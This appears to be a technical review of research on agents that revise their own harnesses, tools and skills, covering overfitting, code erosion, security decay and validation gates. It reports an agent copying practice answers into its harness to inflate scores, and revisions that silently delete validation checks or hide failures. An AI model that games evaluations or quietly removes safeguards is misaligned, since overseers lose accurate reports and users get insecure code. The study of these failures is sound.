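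One agent surveys the files and proposes tools such as a searchable catalogue. Another reads the records of past attempts and proposes repairs. TEAL has no correct answers to check against, so it reruns the practice questions with each changed tool. It keeps the change if at least one rerun meets three conditions:

- The agent used the tool.
- It still finished, with at most a few extra steps.
- If its answer changed, a judging model did not find the old answer better supported.

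With Claude Sonnet 5 and a limit of 15 steps per question, the library raised accuracy from 63.2% to 72.5% on the KramaBench benchmark and from 35.8% to 57.5% on the LakeQA benchmark. That is a gain of only about five of 53 test tasks on KramaBench, but about 17 of 80 on LakeQA. One LakeQA question asked for the violent crime rate in Albany County. The agent finished within four steps every time with the catalogue, but without it took nine or ten steps and chose the wrong table in two of three runs.

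The library helped less when the agent had more steps. At 30 steps, libraries built under tighter step limits raised accuracy from 75.7% to 78.5% on KramaBench and from 59.6% to 68.3% on LakeQA. Libraries built under loose limits sometimes lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that a tight limit makes the feedback clearer, because an agent without the right tool runs out of steps. A developer can set a tight limit during revision and relax it afterwards.

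Giving TEAL the correct answers during revision hardly changed its KramaBench accuracy (72.7%). ISE, a rival method with a weaker check, keeps every tool that runs without an error. It scored 25.8% on LakeQA, ten points below the agent with no added tools. ISE kept one tool, a line-by-line file search, after it succeeded on one simple search, but 121 of the tool's 126 calls in the test timed out.

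*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon agent that diagnoses alarms at warehouse loading docks. The agent follows a written procedure, a decision tree with 44 checks, such as whether an error rate exceeds a threshold. It used to write new code each time it ran a check. Now a model writes one tool per check in advance, tests it on labelled cases and has up to three rounds to repair it.

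A tool passes only if it is right on every one of its held-out cases, of which most checks have nearly 200.

| What the model had when writing the tool | Tools that passed |
| --- | --- |
| The written procedure | 75.7% |
| Procedure and records of an agent doing the check on live data | 84.9% |
| Procedure and rounds of repair | 89.3% |
| All three | 94.5% |

Most of the remaining failures came from flaws in the procedure and the practice cases. For three checks, neither covered certain unusual inputs, such as missing values. For a fourth, the procedure left an averaging period unclear. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.6, adding the missing cases and clarifying the text raised the pass rate to 99.9%.

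On 1,500 past alarms, the tools raised the whole agent's accuracy from 97.2% to 98.2% with one model and from 98.3% to 99.2% with another. Each model made roughly 15 fewer wrong diagnoses, which lowered the error rate by 36% for the first and 53% for the second. In production, the tools also cut the median response time by 42%.

### Keeping revisions general

When a loop revises a harness on only a few dozen tasks, the new rules can easily fit those tasks alone. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added three measures, one after another, to try to prevent this. They revised a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for the final test, using GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off.

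| Version | 50 revision tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Ban and feedback from the agent | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Ban, feedback and selective merging | 66.0% | 60.4% |

Under the ban, an edit cannot name a particular task, test or function. It has to state a general principle and when it applies. This measure alone accounted for 6.8 of the 8.8 points gained on held-out tasks.

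For the second measure, the agent reports after each failed task where the harness hindered it, and the system keeps only complaints that the record supports. This raised the score on the revision tasks but lowered it by 2.6 points on the others. The drop could be chance, but it is also consistent with overfitting. The results on the 50 revision tasks alone would have made the feedback look like a clear success.

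The third measure is to revise executable code and written guidance separately, then merge only the edits that don't conflict. AHE's ablation had already suggested that components can interfere with each other.

AHE reached 54.7% on the held-out tasks after 20 rounds of revision, whereas HarnessCompass ran for only five. The final HarnessCompass version also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.2% to 73.6% without further revision. If you treat the scores as unpaired single runs, the 95% margin on a difference is about 6 points. The gain for GPT-5.4 is therefore convincing, but Claude's 3.4-point gain is only suggestive.

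Showing the agent more tasks per round may also help. In a side experiment on GAIA2, the simulated-phone benchmark, Xu compared rounds of 12 task runs with rounds of 24. With 12, the agent copied practice questions and their answers into the harness, which then scored 55% on practice tasks and 47% on held-out ones. With 24, the harness scored 48% on practice tasks and 54% on held-out ones. Xu ran each setting once, so the scores are weaker evidence than the copied answers.

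### Steadier answers and broken tools

These studies mostly measure how often an agent succeeds, not how consistently. Evo-Bench's general tasks are an exception, because a task counts only if the agent solves it in all three attempts. Sol's revision raised that count from 31 to 38 of 64 tasks, while the harnesses from three other models left it at 31. Without the success rate on single attempts, it is unclear whether the agent became more consistent or became able to solve more tasks.

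The Amazon tools give better evidence of consistency. Kujanpää and colleagues read the runs on which the old and new agents disagreed and found two recurring errors in the old agent. Sometimes it used a similar metric in place of the correct one, and sometimes it reached the right conclusion but reported it wrongly. A fixed tool removes both errors because it does the same calculation every time and returns the verdict directly.

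Their study is also the only one of the five that tested a fallback by switching tools off. With all its tools disabled, the agent went back to writing its own code and was right on 96.9% of alarms, about the same as the 97.2% for an agent trained without tools. The researchers had prepared it by removing tools at random during training. The test covers tools that are visibly unavailable, but not tools that return wrong data.

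A fault of that second kind occurred in production. A data service silently switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75, and a monitoring agent that reviews the tools' logs noticed the shift. In another case, a field had a different type in production than in testing. Freshly written code had adapted to the difference without reporting it, but the fixed tool raised an error, which showed the engineers where the problem was.

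A higher success rate can also come with more silent failures, where a run finishes normally but gives a wrong result. Xu separated these from runs that ended in a visible error or timeout. The next table gives the change in each on the held-out tasks, in percentage points. The last column applies the earlier cost rule, treating errors and timeouts as honest failures.

| Model | Correct | Errors and timeouts | Wrong results | Worth it if a wrong result does less than this many times the good of a right one |
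| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 | −6.0 | +0.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.9 | −8.3 | +3.4 | 1.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 | −9.1 | +7.2 | 0.3 |

For GLM-5.3-Flash, most of the runs that no longer crashed or timed out now finished with a wrong result. In some of those runs, the agent may have reported that it had failed, which would make the change less bad. Sol did not produce more wrong results on the five unseen benchmarks, because most of its runs that had crashed now gave the right answer.

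### Adapting to a single game

Wang and colleagues found much larger gains in games than on Terminal-Bench. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score for a completed level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to the agent's, squared and capped slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 0.25.

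The agents played 25 public games, taking up to 2,000 actions in each. One version of the agent had a fixed harness. A second could keep notes about the game, and a third could also write tools, reusable instructions (called skills) and rules that run automatically.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Notes only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, tools, skills and rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

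In one game, Terra misjudged the size of the symbols it had to match. With notes only, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. In the third version, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

The benefit of tools is less certain than it appears from the averages. For Terra, two of the 25 games account for more than 60% of the difference between the second and third versions. In one of these, the notes-only agent scored 8.8 while the fixed harness scored 71.8, so the notes-only agent may have had a bad run.

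The budget also counts moves in the game but not computation. Opus ran its own tools an average of 132 times per game, and Terra 197 times. Terra completed only slightly more levels with tools than with notes only (4.8 versus 4.6, out of an average of 7.3). Its higher score came mostly from using fewer moves.

On EdgeBench, the agents spent 12 hours on each of five longer games, including NetHack and a transport simulation. Letting them revise the harness raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Most of those revisions changed notes rather than tools.

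In both sets of games, the agent wrote its tools and notes while playing and earned its score on the same game. The agent was adapting to one task, and the experiments don't show that its tools would help in another game. Adapting to a single task can still be worthwhile if the task is long enough for the tools to save more work than they take to write. In ARC-AGI-3, the agents used each tool about ten times on average.

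A newer model, Claude Opus 5.0, has since done far better on ARC-AGI-3. It got a perfect score on all 25 public games with the notes-only harness, so it didn't need the extra tools there.

### Writing a revision and profiting from it

A revision can fail because the model wrote it badly or because the model using it can't take advantage of it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes harness-updating, the ability to turn records of past runs into useful changes, from harness-benefit, the ability to do better with the changed harness. An experiment has to hold one of these abilities fixed to measure the other.

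Evo-Bench compares how well different models update a harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash always used the harness, so the differences in gain, which ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points, reflect which model wrote it (and some luck). Sol's revisions cost over $500 but gained only a little more than GLM-5.2's, which gained 13.8 points for less than $40.

In Xu's experiment, the same model revised the harness and ran in it, but the comparison with Codex helps to separate the two abilities. Luna gained 8.3 points when it ran in Codex, more than any other model gained from a harness written by engineers. It lost 9.2 points in the harness it had revised itself, so it could evidently benefit from a good harness even though it could not write one.

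The trouble began when Luna added code that deleted old messages once the conversation grew long. This code also deleted the user's requests, so runs became longer as the agent searched for the lost information. Luna treated the long runs as useless repetition and, over three rounds, cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

According to Xu, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* found that the strongest models gain less from updates than mid-range ones. This favours having a strong model write the revisions and a cheaper one use them. TEAL works this way when Opus 4.8 builds tools for Sonnet 5, and at Amazon, GLM-4.7 wrote the tools that smaller models call. But the model writing the tools has to be good enough. When the weaker GLM-4.7 Flash wrote the Amazon tools, only 65.8% passed.

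### What the successes share

The clearest gains occurred where the starting code left room for improvement, where the feedback was detailed and reliable, and where the failures came from the tools rather than the model's reasoning, though each condition has exceptions.

The gap between the current harness and a well-built one is a better guide to whether a better harness would help than a low score alone. Office work in Evo-Bench started at only 38.4, but even the human-built harness added just 5.5 points. The gap may also explain why Xu's loop raised Sol from 66.7% to 84.7% on held-out Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, while Wang and colleagues found no gain on the same benchmark with other models. Both studies started with little more than a shell, but the shell in Wang and colleagues' harness apparently already had a time limit.

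Even a large gap between the starting harness and a better one doesn't guarantee that revision will help. On GAIA2, Sol scored 43% with the starting harness and 53% with Codex, but its evolved harnesses averaged 42.7%. The evolved harnesses took longer over each call to the simulated phone's apps, and some tasks require the agent to act on time. The Amazon agent started above 97% and still halved its errors with one of its models. Its developers had enough labelled cases to find rare mistakes.

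TEAL shows that feedback can be trustworthy without including correct answers. Detailed feedback isn't always enough, since Luna received the same kind of records as Sol and misread them. The records can also leave out a whole kind of task. Xu later ran two more rounds on a different benchmark, with a few old GAIA2 tasks mixed in. In the last round, Sol added a rule that ended a task once the agent had messaged the user. None of the GAIA2 tasks in that batch needed work after a message. On held-out tasks that did, the number solved fell from eight of 20 to zero.

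The third condition fits Sol, whose gain came almost entirely from runs that had previously crashed or timed out, but not GLM-5.3. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from runs that had finished with a wrong answer, though the interval for that part only just excludes zero. Terra's misreading of symbols was also the model's own mistake, and a tool fixed it. The condition therefore seems too narrow, because a revision can also help with a model's mistakes if a program can do the difficult step, such as comparing two images, for the model.

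Revising a tool's code can't resolve an ambiguous question. On the Treasury documents, Codex and, in one run, Sol's evolved harness each scored about three points below the starting harness. Xu traced the wrong answers to ambiguous questions, such as ones that didn't specify whether a year was fiscal or calendar. At Amazon, the unclear averaging period caused a similar problem. The repair loop fitted the tool to its practice cases and moved it away from the written procedure. The fix was for a person to rewrite the procedure.

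## What many rounds of revision do to the code

Code that an agent revises after every failure tends to grow, because the usual repair is to add a branch, such as a retry, a check or a special case. The agent rarely removes a branch, because unneeded code rarely causes a failure that would draw attention to it. Each added branch can also be wrong and needs a test.

Telling the agent to keep its additions few isn't a reliable fix. In *When Rules Learn* (2026), agents revised their own rules for finding relevant legal cases and were told to keep no more than about six active. An agent using a small Qwen model kept 38 on average. One using gpt-oss-120b followed the limit more closely, but it discarded several rules that worked almost as well as the best ones it kept.

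### Counting the paths

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. In most code it is one more than the number of decisions, where each `if`, loop and `except` counts as a decision.

```python
def to_yen(amount, rate):                   # complexity 1
    return amount * rate

def to_yen(amount, rate, backup, fee):      # complexity 3
    if rate is None:
        rate = backup
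    if amount > 1000:
        fee = 0
    return amount * rate + fee
```

Each of the two decisions can go either way, which gives four routes through the second function. Only three are independent, because the fourth recombines choices that the others already include. The number of routes grows much faster than the complexity. Ten such decisions in a row give a complexity of 11 but 1,024 routes, so testing every combination is rarely practical.

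The exchange-rate tool went from no decisions in its first version to eleven in its last, spread over four functions with a complexity of 3 or 4 each. If an agent had written them all into `get_rate`, that function would have a complexity of at least 12. Programmers often treat anything above 10 as a warning sign.

### Programs that agents keep extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents build on their own code for several stages. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent receives new requirements and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure. For example, one problem starts with a search tool for Python files and later adds other languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific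 code throughout the first version then has a lot to rewrite.

The main measure of structural decay is erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. With $C(f)$ for the complexity of a function and $L(f)$ for its number of lines,

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{C(f) > 10} C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}}{\sum_{\text{all } f} C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}}.$$

The exchange-rate tool scores 0 with its decisions in four functions, and would score 1 with all of them in one.

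Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, which covered 15 models. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase came from adding features, which requires more functions, but growth alone doesn't raise erosion. Agents tended to patch new logic into functions that were already complicated. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 gave each of seven command-line flags its own pair of branches in the main function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines.

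Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories on GitHub. The repositories' average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and erosion rose over time in 53% of them. The comparison probably overstates the human programmers' advantage slightly, because the agents' programs are small and new, and a single long function makes up a larger share of a small program than of a mature one.

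A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. In two of the three models tested, the code started out better with this prompt but still decayed. The share of stages at which GPT-5.5's program passed every test got worse, falling from 14.8% to 9.2%.

These tasks extend a program to meet new requirements, while hardening a tool leaves its job the same. New features need new code, so the growth figures are weak evidence of how fast the code would deteriorate in a tool whose job doesn't change. But agents hardening a tool could easily have the same habit of adding code to the nearest function, because a handler for the latest failure is also quickest to write where the failure occurred.

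Tests may not reveal the damage from repeated revision. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark of agents resolving software issues, examined cases where a model's code got worse during repeated patching. For three strong models, the code in 85% to 98% of those cases lost structural quality but still ran correctly. Code from the weaker MiniMax M2.7 usually lost structural quality and also stopped running correctly.

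Structural decay is fairly easy to prevent if the agent gets measurements while it works. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) sent the agent a short report after each change that listed every changed function with a complexity above 6. A control group received the same instructions without the measurements. On SlopCodeBench, three of the four models ended with erosion between 0.43 and 0.70 in the control group and close to zero with the reports. For the fourth, Claude Haiku 5.5, the instructions alone brought erosion down to 0.05.

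The simpler programs were not more correct. Agents given reports on both complexity and test coverage passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests on SlopCodeBench (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). A second analysis of the same data did find a small loss, so the reports may slightly reduce correctness. Much of the fall in erosion came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use helper functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of that fall remained for the three models with high erosion. Total branching still fell by 14% to 21%.

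Splitting a function makes each part easier to read and test, but a better complexity score is not evidence that a tool gives more correct answers. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in projects longer than those in these benchmarks, which is plausible but untested.

### Security under repeated improvement

Repeated revision can also remove important code. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ten short C and Java programs that had passed security checks. The model revised each program ten times in a row under four kinds of request: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or make it better.

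Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of revision. The starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, so this increase must be relative to an earlier round, not the original code. The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities of any severity in the early rounds and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Requests for features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, and even requests for better security led to 38. In one case, the model removed the bounds checks from memory-handling code in the first round to make it faster.

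More complex versions had more vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that complexity caused them, since both went up as the rounds went on.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automatic gate prevents such damage. GPT-5-Nano, a small model from 2025, revised 24 short programs for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, giving 96 sequences. One gate used a static-analysis scanner, which searches code for known vulnerability patterns without running it, and rejected any change that added a match. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the first and last versions in each sequence and looked for security problems that the scanner's rules didn't cover.

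| Gate | Sequences that ended with more hidden security problems |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% |
| Static analysis | 20.8% |
| Tests | 22.9% |
| Static analysis and tests | 12.5% |
| Full system | 2.1% |

None of the sequences with the static-analysis gate got worse by the scanner's count of serious findings. But the scanner's rules match dangerous code, and deleting a defence often leaves nothing for them to match. When a user asked for simpler code, the model deleted the function that validated user input. When a user asked for faster code, it replaced specific error handling with an empty handler that discarded every exception. Both edits passed the scan, and the second can make the code fail silently, which earlier revisions may have been written to prevent.

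The rise from 12.5% to 20.8% is a difference of eight sequences, with 96 in each group, and could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.12$). The result is better evidence that the gate didn't prevent the hidden damage than that it caused more. Chen and colleagues suggest that a passing scan encourages the model to attempt larger rewrites, but the total amount of changed code was almost the same with or without the gate.

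The full system did much better, by a margin too large to be due to chance. Before each round it lists the program's defences, such as validation functions and permission checks, and it rejects any edit that removes an important one without an equivalent replacement. It also runs the tests and the scanner, limits the size of each edit, and returns to the last accepted version if repeated attempts fail. The drawback was that it rejected 39% of proposed edits.

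An earlier experiment with GPT-4o seems to contradict the result for static analysis. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) showed the model the scanner's findings in each round and kept a new version only if its combined score for tests and findings was no worse. The share of insecure programs fell from over 40% to about 14% within ten rounds. However, the same scanner guided the revisions and measured the result, so deleting a validation function would not have counted against the model.

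Kadam (2026) found the same limitation in *Beyond Passing Tests* after rerunning ten techniques for improving code quality with matched budgets. Loops based on static analysis clearly beat picking the best of several samples only when the code was scored by the analyzers' own issue counts. A model acting as judge rated the loops' code lower for all four models tested. A scanner helps remove the problems it detects, but something else has to protect the defences it doesn't recognise.

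### Rewriting with no feedback

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, studied revision without any gate. The models revised skills, which are experts' written instructions for doing a kind of task, but not the scripts that came with them, so the study did not test revision of code. Six models each rewrote every skill thirty times. They were told to find problems and improve the skill, but they did not run a task or see a score. Each model then used its own rewritten skills on 87 tasks.

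The models passed 40.2% of tasks on average with the experts' versions. The rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 points lower after five, and 14.6 points lower after thirty. All six models lost at least ten points.

To find out what had been lost, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic. They split the expert documents into items, such as steps and commands, and counted how many of the model's ten skills contained each item. The models were more likely to keep items they would have written themselves. Across three benchmarks, 84.2% of the items found in all ten skills survived thirty rounds of rewriting, compared with 23.1% of the items found in none.

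Restoring the lost items showed that this loss caused much of the decline. Restoring those the model never wrote by itself raised the pass rate from 25.7% to 34.5%, while restoring the others raised it only to 30.1%.

Code may be exposed to the same loss. A model may remove a long pause that one service needs, or a check that someone added after an outage, if its input doesn't explain why the code is there. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, but the validation function that GPT-5-Nano deleted is a similar case. Tests can give code some protection that a document lacks, because they can fail when such a line is deleted.

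### Revision with validation

Results are much better when each rewrite has to pass a test. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) also revised skill documents, using three models and five benchmarks. In each of up to ten rounds, the model received records of its runs and proposed at most four small edits. The edited skill replaced the current one only if the score on validation tasks didn't fall.

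Validation selected a revised skill in 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and nine of those 11 skills beat the original on separate test tasks. The largest gains, 29 to 38 points, were on spreadsheet editing. Agents had been writing formulas that left the required cells empty, and one revised skill included an instruction to reopen the saved file and check the cells. Guo and colleagues, who found a 15-point loss, used different tasks and documents, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much validation adds.

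Only 55 of the 388 proposals set a new best validation score. All 11 chosen skills came from runs in which the model saw its failures, sometimes alongside successes. In one run that showed it only successes, the model inferred a false rule from eight successful attempts and changed the required answer format. That edit cut the validation score from 40.0% to 11.4%, and the gate rejected it.

### When to stop and which version to keep

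Most improvements come early, but always stopping after a few rounds would miss some of the best versions. In Liu and colleagues' runs, 38 of the 167 candidates from the first four rounds set a new best, compared with 17 of the 221 from later rounds, but six of the 11 chosen skills came from rounds 6 to 9. A better rule is to stop after a set number of rounds without a new best. Liu and colleagues stopped after five regressions or empty rounds in a row, with a maximum of ten rounds.

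Late improvements deserve some suspicion. One run on a question-answering benchmark scored 81.0% in round 1 and did not beat that until round 9, when it scored 82.0%. The validation set had 200 questions, so the gain amounted to two questions.

Open-ended requests to improve the code stop helping sooner. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) had Codex and Claude Code refactor the same code repeatedly, using five models. Most of the improvement in complexity and other quality measures came in the first turn, while later turns added code and made parts of the code more dependent on each other. In Blyth and colleagues' experiment, many programs were hard to improve further by the third or fourth round. If no particular failure is left to fix, another round is more likely to make the code worse than better.

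The loop should return the version with the best validation score, not the last one. On the spreadsheet tasks, one run peaked in round 3, and all five later candidates scored lower. SICA's scores were similarly uneven.

The version that scores best on validation can still be worse than the original. On a maths benchmark, GPT-5.5's chosen skill solved two more of 35 validation problems than the original but seven fewer of 106 test problems. The original should stay available for rollback until the new version has beaten it on held-out tasks.

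### Rerunning old failures

A later round can undo an earlier repair while the average score stays flat or rises. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with simulated trading tasks. Agents updated their notes or skills on one kind of task, then on three other kinds, and the researchers retested them on the first kind at the end.

With the SkillOpt method, performance on the first kind of task fell in 20.8% of sequences. An agent that never updated anything got worse in 23.6%, just from random variation. But when SkillOpt's performance fell, the average drop was almost twice as large as the non-updating agent's. An average can hide rare, large losses, so the revision loop should rerun the specific failed tasks that earlier rounds fixed.

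*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool that saves these cases automatically. When a coding session fixes something that was broken, the tool stores the broken code, the user's request and a script that checks for success. For tool-using code, the stored case should also include the fault that caused the failure, since the real service may work normally during the rerun.

Old test cases catch problems only in the code they run. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 22.9% of revision sequences ended with more hidden security problems, even though every accepted edit had passed the tests. Each security defence in the code therefore needs its own test.

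### Deleting handlers that never fire

An error handler that hasn't run in months is a candidate for deletion, but it may be needed for an outage that happens once a year. It can be deleted if the code still passes a test that simulates the fault without it, or if the fault can no longer occur because the service has shut down.

Cortex applies a similar rule to written instructions for coding agents. It tests one instruction at a time by running the saved tasks several times with and without it, and it deletes only instructions it has seen in use. It reached the expected verdict on six of eight instructions, but on only two of the four that Giampieri had planted with a known right answer.

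A change of model is a good time to remove additions that corrected the old model's habits. One set of four instructions raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate by 66.7 points but Claude Sonnet 5's by only 5.6, because the newer model already followed most of the conventions. Cortex then marked two of the instructions as removable. Timeouts and retries have to stay, because a better model doesn't make an exchange-rate service any more reliable.

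Deleting code seems safer than reorganising it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* found that, across releases of a coding harness, removing unused code (817 lines in one release) was associated with lower token use. Releases with a larger share of refactoring tended to solve fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.37). Both findings are only correlations, and developers may refactor most when a harness is already working badly.

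### Human review between rounds

Shukla and colleagues recommend that a person review the code between rounds. They deliberately left people out of their experiment, so it shows what can happen without review but not how much review would help.

Reviewing the diff can catch damage that automatic checks missed. A reviewer who knows why the code was there can easily spot a deleted validation function or a newly emptied error handler. A reviewer with little time should therefore read the deleted lines first and the changed handlers next. Small edits make this practical, which is another reason to limit how many lines a round may change.

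People also don't have to review every proposed revision. In Liu and colleagues' runs, 55 of the 388 revisions set a new best validation score, and people could have reviewed only those.
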